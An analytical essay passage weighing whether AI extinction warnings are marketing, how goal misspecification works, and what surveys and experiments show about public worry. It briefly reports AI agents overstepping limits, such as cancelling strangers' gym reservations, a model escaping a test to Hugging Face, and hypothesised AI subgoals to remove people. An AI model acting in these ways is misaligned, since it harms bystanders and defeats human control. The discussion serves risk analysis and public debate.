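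When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that the warning could be both alarm and advertisement, whether or not anyone intended it, because an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails.

The charge that these stories serve AI companies confuses a speaker's motive, the effect of a claim and whether the claim is true. A burglar-alarm salesman who says that burglaries are rising may want his commission or may be worried about his neighbours, and his warning may sell alarms or put people off. Neither his motive nor the effect on sales determines whether burglaries are rising, which can be checked against police figures. Similarly, critics who prove that an executive profits from talking about extinction have learned something about the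 effect of that talk and perhaps about the motive, but nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

Serazio's evidence about the effect is mixed. He notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others asked for a pause. But the investment also followed the release of ChatGPT, which is the explanation Swoboda and colleagues prefer. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes suggest letting AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. Companies do not seem to use the threat of extinction to sell AI to consumers, so investors are the more likely audience for it.

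Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks the risk gives them a justification for building the technology: if conscientious people do not build it, worse people will. That belief would be convenient for anyone who works at Anthropic, though people can hold convenient beliefs honestly.

The belief also explains how hope and fear can serve the same company. Someone who believes AI could bring both cures and extinction will want a careful company to build it. People who heard only about cures would have no reason to prefer one developer to another, and they might ban the product if they heard only about extinction. Amodei has told both stories, publishing a long warning fifteen months after the essay on cures, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Quartz wrote that the warning also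 read like a "positioning statement". That reading is reasonable, though someone who sincerely held the same opinions would have written much the same essay.

### Warnings and regulation

Critics also suspect that companies warn of disaster to get the rules they want. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it should supervise. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on outside testing, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $15 million would have to close. The large company might well support such a rule.

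The former Trump official David Sacks made this accusation conditionally when the heads of the largest AI laboratories backed slower development in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know their position was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season manoeuvre. This is a useful test, because a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to restrain itself first.

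The results so far are inconclusive. In August the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI suspended the training of its most advanced models for two weeks because its safety systems could not keep up. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to independent evaluators. Both steps require some sacrifice, but two weeks is short, and evaluators do not by themselves slow development.

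The companies' response to an actual bill also fits the theory poorly. In 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. A year later OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also objected, although the bill covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train and so would have burdened the largest companies rather than start-ups. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported the bill. Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

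OpenAI's opposition is therefore consistent with self-interest. But it is hard to see the warnings as a campaign for favourable rules if they helped to produce a bill that the company then had to fight. Legislators would have had less reason to write it if nobody in the industry had mentioned catastrophe. The episode is a reason to doubt how much regulation OpenAI really wanted, but it doesn't show that the risks were invented, since a company can believe in a danger and still dislike a particular law.

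Berkowitz suggests a more defensive motive for the statements of September 2026. Data centres were unpopular, elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. By volunteering for moderate restraint, the executives may have hoped to avoid harsher restrictions imposed by others. In that case, they were trying to limit the damage from a fear that had already spread, rather than spreading it to attract customers.

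### Who paid for the slowdown talk

If the executives' statements were an advertisement for AI, they lowered the market value of companies that supply it. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the statements, the chipmaker Nvidia closed 3.3% lower and Micron about 5% lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Zheng (2026), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* ("Talk of an AI slowdown hits chip shares"), put Nvidia's loss at 176.6 billion dollars of market value.

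However, shares in some AI companies rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2% and Microsoft and Meta up about 1.5% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). The analyst Gil Luria explained that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns from those they already had. At least one company on the cautious side therefore gained, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had endorsed the slowdown.

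It is also unclear how much of the fall the statements caused. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, and the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%. By Zheng's figures, Nvidia lost 8.32% over the five trading days that ended that Monday, and more than half of that decline came before the executives spoke, although Coxon's warning was already in the news. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose motives critics most suspect, were not yet publicly traded. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That delays a large reward that its owners can still collect later.

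Share prices reflect what investors expected, not why anybody spoke, but they do show that AI companies do not all have the same interest in talk of doom. On the day of the fall, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, praised Coxon's courage but said that the panic had created a false choice between rapid innovation and safety. The next day, Amodei repeated his call for a slower pace, while Huang told the industry to run as fast as it could. Huang's company sells the chips, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of his interests should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

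### People with less to sell

Many of the warnings came from people who do not run companies. Zheng names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher there, as well as Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Current employees have salaries to protect, and former ones may still own shares. But resigning and then calling a former employer's work a gamble with everyone's lives seems unlikely to raise the company's value. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but accepts him as a witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think. He complains that reporters rarely separate this testimony from Coxon's speculation about the future.

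Academic warnings are older than the companies. Wiener published his in 1964, and Russell replied to Lanier a year before OpenAI was founded. Academics can have reputations and grants at stake, and a disinterested author can still be wrong. But the argument about badly chosen objectives existed before companies could use it to advertise anything, so it cannot have come from marketing, even if marketing has since helped to spread it.

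Talk of extinction may also fail as a diversion. Jones, who thinks it is self-promotion disguised as self-criticism, expects the public to grow suspicious and conclude that companies are masking everyday harms such as copyright theft. People who reached that conclusion would pay more attention to those harms.

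## The argument that frightening stories prompt useful caution

If Jones is right, talk of extinction may draw people's attention back to everyday harms by making them suspicious of AI companies. Defenders of frightening stories hope for a more direct effect, that fear makes people careful. They argue that a story can make an abstract argument understandable, that it can move people to support safeguards, and that those safeguards can reduce immediate harms as well as remote ones. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, someone may understand a story's moral and do nothing, and a frightened parliament may pass a law that has no effect on deepfakes.

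### What King Midas explains

In the Greek myth, the god Dionysus grants King Midas a wish, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. He soon finds he can no longer eat, and in some versions he also turns his daughter into gold. Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, used the story to sum up his argument in reply to Lanier. In December 2026, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, was still applying it to advanced systems that receive a poorly thought-out prompt.

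Midas wants to live well and believes that gold will let him. Living well is hard to put into words, so he asks for gold, which is easy to name. His wish makes no exception for food or his daughter, because it doesn't occur to him that they are at stake. The power he receives acts on the wish alone, and it is too effective. If only one object in a thousand had turned to gold at his touch, he would have become rich and still been able to eat. An AI developer is in a similar position when she wants something complicated, gives a system a simpler goal that she can measure, and then makes the system very good at achieving it.

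*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mistake mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine can eventually raise the features in its goal only by lowering others. The paper's example is a platform that recommends posts and videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and judges the platform by the sum of its scores on all four. The squares of those scores can add up to no more than 100. The machine's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

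Suppose that the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no score can fall below zero. The starting scores here are invented.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's goal | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer benefits, because revenue and engagement start so low that small sacrifices elsewhere bring large improvements in them. After the midpoint, the machine's score keeps rising while the designer's total falls, eventually below where it started. A manager who watched only the machine's score would see steady progress throughout.

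Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a machine settles into a final state, it drives every feature missing from its goal down to its minimum. They also showed that the loss can grow without limit, roughly when gains in one feature cannot make up indefinitely for losses in another and the neglected feature has enough room to fall. The proof assumes a fixed goal. If the person can revise the goal at regular intervals, the machine can remain useful. Midas escapes in much the same way when Dionysus lets him wash the power off in a river. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that people who get three wishes from a genie always need the third to undo the first two.

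Midas might have tried adding an exception for food to his wish. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that this is not a complete solution, because the number of unacceptable actions a wish would have to rule out can grow exponentially. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation affect whether an action is acceptable, there are more than a million combinations to consider.

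The Midas myth applies to present products at least as well as to extinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell blame goals based on engagement for some of the clickbait, misinformation and addiction online. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) connects Midas to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. This also happens without AI. For example, a school that wants better exam results may stop entering its weakest pupils.

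However, the myth leaves out part of the argument about extinction. The golden touch has no plans and does not resist when Midas asks Dionysus to remove it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's warning that an AI system pursuing the goal people gave it may develop subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. Somebody who knew only the myth might expect that there would still be time to undo the mistake.

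Midas also suffers from his own wish, whereas an AI agent may harm strangers, who can't protect themselves by being careful what they wish for. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a "Dionysus" failure, the agent takes a request too literally, such as by buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. In a "golem" failure, it does what the user wanted but damages whatever is in the way. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

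Some experimental evidence suggests that fiction helps people form a clear idea of a technology. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed participants a full-length film, and those who saw one with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterward than those who saw a control film. But a clear idea can be wrong. Someone may finish *The Terminator* with a definite picture of a dangerous robot and no idea that a program without a body could break into a company's computers.

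### Price's case for examining unlikely disasters

The Midas story shows how a goal can go wrong, but not how likely a badly chosen goal is to kill everyone. Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people should examine this possibility even if it is improbable, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Suppose an AI product has a 50% chance of causing 10,000 deaths over the next decade, and AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. Multiplying deaths by probability gives an expected loss of 5,000 lives from the product and 80,000 from extinction. Extinction is 16 times worse by this measure, although it will almost certainly never happen. Its expected loss would be smaller than the product's only if its probability were below about 1 in 1.6 million.

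These figures help identify which risks deserve examination, but deciding where to spend money also depends on how much the spending would reduce each risk. If a million dollars of product testing would prevent a tenth of the product's expected deaths, it would save 500 lives on average. If the same million, spent on research into loss of control, would reduce the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its size, it would save 80 on average. The money should then go to product testing, even though extinction is the larger risk. Price accepts that limited time and money force choices, and thinks this is a reason to plan for short-term and long-term risks together.

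Price also distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers, using examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency department accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free because it tries above all not to convict the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk could kill everyone, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss it, including the editors of *Nature*. But a false alarm about AI can also do serious harm, usually far more than keeping a healthy patient in hospital overnight. If fear delayed an AI-designed vaccine by a year, people would die who would otherwise have lived.

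Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied seals called O-rings for the booster rockets, thought cold weather could make the seals fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure per 100,000 launches. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

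As Price admits, Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while AGI had neither a finished design nor a launch date. The case also supports listening to engineers more than it supports telling stories. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months before the launch of a catastrophe with loss of human life, so the managers went ahead despite having a frightening description of the risk.

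### A golem in the attic

An obvious objection is that Price's reasoning could justify attention to any catastrophe that somebody imagines. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Suppose a man in the street demands ten dollars and says that otherwise a golem in his attic will kill all 8 billion people. A passer-by who thinks there is a one in a billion chance that this is true should expect refusal to lead to eight deaths on average, which is far worse than losing ten dollars. If she thinks it is less likely, he can raise the death toll by including the inhabitants of other planets. A ministry that reasoned in this way would spend its whole budget on the worst catastrophe anyone described, however unlikely it was.

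Price replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The man with the attic has no relevant expertise, and the probability in his case is tiny. But Evan Hubinger works on AI safety, and his estimate of more than 10% is at least a hundred million times larger than one in a billion.

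Nobody can check Hubinger's figure, so the reply is weaker than it looks, but it does not need a figure that high. If his estimate is a hundred times too high, the risk is still about 1 in 1,000. Price's crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species is far lower. He takes it from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

Examining a danger can also take little effort. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of fears about runaway AI, begins with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Someone asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They took an imagined catastrophe seriously without giving up their project or investigating every other disaster anyone could invent. They could trust the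 answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions well. Nobody has comparable equations for AI, so an inquiry into its dangers can go on for decades and use more and more resources.

### Two films of 1983

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and starts a simulation that the machine nearly turns into a real nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan in *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched the film on its opening weekend and soon afterwards asked his top general, John Vessey, whether something like that could happen. Vessey investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

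This is better evidence than a law that merely followed a film, because the president asked about the film and an official went to find the answer. But it does not prove that the directive depended on the film. In 1967, the engineer Willis Ware had warned about break-ins to shared military computers, and the screenwriters consulted him. Later in the summer of 1983, the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. The film probably brought an existing concern to the president sooner, but nobody can say when, or whether, he would have acted without it.

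The directive dealt with break-ins and leaks. So a story about a computer that mistakes a simulation for a war and almost ends the world contributed to rules against much more ordinary dangers. The rules were not ideal, because they gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, a role in protecting unclassified information. In 1987, Congress moved responsibility for most civilian government computers elsewhere.

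The evidence that *The Day After* prompted useful caution is weaker. The television film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas, and about 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. Reagan, who had seen it in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The diary shows that the film affected his mood, but it doesn't show that the film led to the treaty. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who also wanted an agreement. The political scientist William Adams and his colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy. That counts against a large immediate effect on the public, although weeks of publicity could have influenced people before the first survey.

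Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, nevertheless list *The Day After* among films that mobilised the public, but argue that it is a poor precedent for stories about extinction from AI. Viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has comparable memories of a machine takeover.

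### Fear of "killer robots"

Campaigners against weapons that select their own targets call them killer robots, and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes a survey of 1,000 Americans in which the political scientist Charli Carpenter had already found general concern about such weapons. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that support for a campaign to ban them did not change when the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

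Michael Horowitz reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. An argument about military need seems to have changed people's views, although a frightening name did not.

Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the influence of films in another survey of 1,000 Americans, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked respondents which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half were reminded of science fiction beforehand. The researchers also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

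People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation does not show that the films changed their views, because people who already distrust machines may like such films. But the researchers also varied the order of the questions, and among the most dedicated fans, those who answered the film questions first were even more opposed. This suggests that being reminded of the films increased fans' opposition, although the finding is about a small subgroup.

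The experiment gives better evidence about cause than either film does, and it found no effect on most people. With about 500 people in each half, though, it could easily have missed a difference of less than six percentage points on a yes-or-no question. It also tested a short reminder rather than a lifetime of watching films. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, such as unease about letting a machine decide whom to kill.

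### Which messages people say would move them

Saying in a survey that you dislike a weapon takes no effort, so campaigners need to know what would make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the respondent picked the most and least persuasive as a reason to do something such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

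Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. That theme ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. Their test supports only part of this, because relationships were not one of the six themes and the mental health messages also did badly. One of these messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled the average down. Without it, the theme scored zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

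The method also forces people to rank messages, so a respondent who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 still has to put some last, as does one who would ignore them all. The low score shows that extinction messages persuaded people less than the alternatives, but they may still have persuaded some. The test also did not measure whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead to fewer signatures than its score suggests.

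Two of the explanations Trippenbach and colleagues offer for the ranking are that people avoid reminders of death and that they find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI. Simple disbelief in the danger would explain the ranking equally well.

Their figures on Google searches show only the order of events. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The reports are a plausible cause of the rise, but search figures alone can't rule out others.

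The researchers would all benefit from finding that the right campaign can succeed. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to make the public act on AI risk, and their co-authors work at the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. However, the researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their result is more believable because it goes against the message that persuaded them. The research predates the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how familiar the danger feels.

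### Stories about the reader's own life

If extinction messages fail because people cannot relate to them, a story set in the reader's own life might do better. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such stories in October 2026 with risks other than AI. Its system asks about a person's circumstances and uses a language model to begin a story about an event in that person's life. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes, with short suggestions from the model.

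The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. Another read a ready-made story about science, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, used a scenario about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and registered their hypotheses in advance, so the differences between groups are good evidence of cause.

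| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 standard deviations means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than about 65% of those who read the ready-made one.

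The personal stories made both risks feel close but substantially changed opinions only about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. If so, personal stories about AI might also change few opinions, since AI has been in the news constantly. The comparison with the ready-made story is less clear for science funding, because that story differed in mood as well as in being about somebody else. It was hopeful and described a girl whose doctors cured her cancer.

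People who wrote about satellites also said they were more willing to vote against politicians who would cut spending on satellite security. The researchers asked only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether this willingness lasted until an election. Some participants complained that the satellite scenario was too much like doomsday to believe. Others became so absorbed in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy, a mild form of misdescription.

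Ashkinaze and colleagues built the system they tested, so they had reason to hope it would work, but they reported the weak result on science funding and published the code. They also warn that somebody could use the method to make an invented risk feel personal. The method makes a risk feel closer whether or not the risk is real, so feeling close to a danger doesn't show that it is likely.

### Whether frightening stories discourage people

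None of this shows whether stories of doom make people feel that nothing can be done. A respondent to the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues might have ranked an extinction message last because it made her feel helpless, because she did not believe it, or because she was about to lose her job.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments on dystopian fiction. The researchers found no evidence that the fiction reduced people's political trust or their belief that they could influence politics, but it made them more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

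This is evidence against the idea that bleak fiction generally makes people give up. But many dystopian stories feature a cruel government that the heroes can fight. A story in which AI kills everyone by surprise offers no example of people fighting back, so it may be more discouraging. The finding on violence is also a problem for defenders of frightening stories, because a story that prompts useful caution in one reader, such as writing to a legislator, may persuade another that sabotage is acceptable.

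### Safeguards against both kinds of risk

If fear does win support for safeguards, the effect on immediate harms depends on which safeguards people get. Trippenbach and colleagues list several that could help with both kinds of risk, including safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor with access to a model could check both whether it encourages suicide and whether it hides its reasoning.

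Trippenbach and colleagues want to begin with rules against present harms and then use those rules against catastrophic ones. They compare this to the way air quality, wildlife and energy security came together as "the environment", but they do not expect it to happen automatically. Safeguards adopted to prevent catastrophe would also help with present harms. If a parliament required audits because it feared extinction, investigators could use them to find biased decisions, provided that the law required auditors to look for them.

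Schneier and Raghavan propose tests that show how folklore can inspire a safeguard of this kind. The tests would put an AI agent in a sealed copy of a real system, tempt it with shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, and give more weight to failures that would do more harm. They could catch an agent that cancels strangers' gym reservations and, with a bigger temptation, one that breaks into a company. The copy would need to be sealed better than OpenAI's test was when its model reached Hugging Face.

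Other safeguards deal with only one kind of risk. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that campaigns about present harms could stall once they have won age restrictions on chatbots. Those restrictions might protect a 14-year-old, but they would not stop a model from escaping during a test. A ban on training larger models, in turn, would not stop landlords from using their existing software to reject tenants unfairly.

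## Experiments on what people worry about after meeting AI stories

Public support for both kinds of safeguard depends partly on whether people can worry about both kinds of danger at once. Critics of extinction talk tend to assume that fearing one danger makes people fear another less, while some defenders expect fears to add up. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly on climate change, and researchers have run similar tests on AI since 2024.

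### A finite pool of worry

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people have a finite pool of worry, so their concern about the environment falls when something else frightens them more. *Unveiling the global nexus* contrasts this with affect generalisation, in which fear of one threat spreads to others. A driver who has just passed a crash might forget the strange noise in her engine, as Weber's idea predicts, or start worrying about her brakes and tyres as well.

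*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* adds a third possibility, that people under an acute threat deliberately put a slower one aside. Someone with a burst pipe may stop thinking about her pension for a week and still say, if asked, that it matters a great deal. If people treat AI risks this way, a survey asking how serious biased algorithms are would show no change, even though fewer people were doing anything about them.

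Early evidence supported the idea of a finite pool of worry. During the recession that began in 2008, people became less concerned about climate change, and some began to doubt that it was real or severe. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test, a survey of 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, 1,858 of whom were surveyed again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

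School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires also took place in the 14 months between the surveys, and could have raised concern about the climate by as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because the pandemic was much closer to people's lives, and because respondents who had heard of those events did not change their answers more than others did. They suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

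People did change what they wrote about. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a known location in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064% between March and August 2020. Extra tweets about the virus could have reduced this share, but they would explain the whole fall only if the total number of tweets had more than doubled. People apparently wrote less about climate change even though they considered it just as serious as before.

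Other studies disagree. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate did fall during COVID-19 and during armed conflicts. *Unveiling the global nexus* cites a study in which describing climate change as a secondary issue during the pandemic reduced support for climate measures. On either side of the AI debate, telling people that one danger matters less than another may lower support for action more than the other danger does by itself.

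*Credible Threat* found that people who saw the coronavirus or climate change as more threatening also tended to support more government spending on research to reduce that risk. This is only a correlation, but if worry does increase support for spending, a fall in worry about an immediate harm could eventually reduce funding for research on it.

Unlike a virus and a warming climate, which have separate causes, biased decisions and loss of control both come from AI, often from the same companies, so fear of one should spread more easily to the other. However, the British public had decades to form stable opinions about climate change, while many harms from AI are only a few years old, so opinions about them may be less stable.

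### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis directly on AI in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because they like its result.

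Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across subjects.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed two things, and in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

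Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally on impact. This is surprising, since one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, and it suggests that people used the impact scale rather loosely.

The table gives the effect of the doom headlines on the average rating.

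| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Immediate harms: capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
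| Immediate harms: capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms: impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An average rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single point, say from 3 to 4, while the other three stay the same. So the five headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more plausible but did not greatly change how readers saw AI overall.

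A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three or four would pass that threshold by chance alone. The adjusted P values correct for this.

After the correction, only three of the ten changes are significant, and all three are increases. In the first and third experiments, doom headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first, they also made it seem more capable of causing immediate harms. Mowshowitz concludes in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that information about existential risk seems to clearly increase concern about immediate risks. This is too strong, because the increase was smaller in the third experiment and was not significant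 after the correction. The results fit affect generalisation slightly better than a finite pool of worry, but a reader could reasonably conclude that doom headlines hardly affected opinions about immediate harms.

### A fall of 0.42

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms an average of 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. Critics would predict this if job losses and deepfakes seem less serious when compared with the end of humanity. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is only slightly weaker evidence than a value of 0.049 would be.

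The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. The same rating rose by 0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. That P value implies a plausible range for the effect from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The third experiment is therefore good evidence against a fall as large as 0.42, at least among Americans, but it does not rule out a small one. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

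Two differences between the experiments might explain their disagreement. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and they may have reacted differently from the Americans, but the article does not report results for each country. Each participant in the second experiment also rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in the third rated all of the statements. Or the fall may have been due to chance.

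The readers whose impact ratings fell in the second experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely, by 0.36 points, although that increase is far from significant after correction. If their average ratings had started at 6 for likelihood and 7 for impact, multiplying the two as a rough measure of expected harm would give 42 before the headlines and 41.8 (6.36 × 6.58) afterwards. This is only an illustration, because the ratings are not real probabilities or quantities of damage, but it shows how a reader could rate a harm's impact lower and still take the harm about as seriously overall.

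### Rating a danger and choosing between dangers

The three measures cover what people think AI can do, what will probably happen and how much it would matter, but not how worried they are. Someone could give the same answers about deepfakes before and after reading about extinction, yet now worry most about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested worry less directly than the beliefs it depends on.

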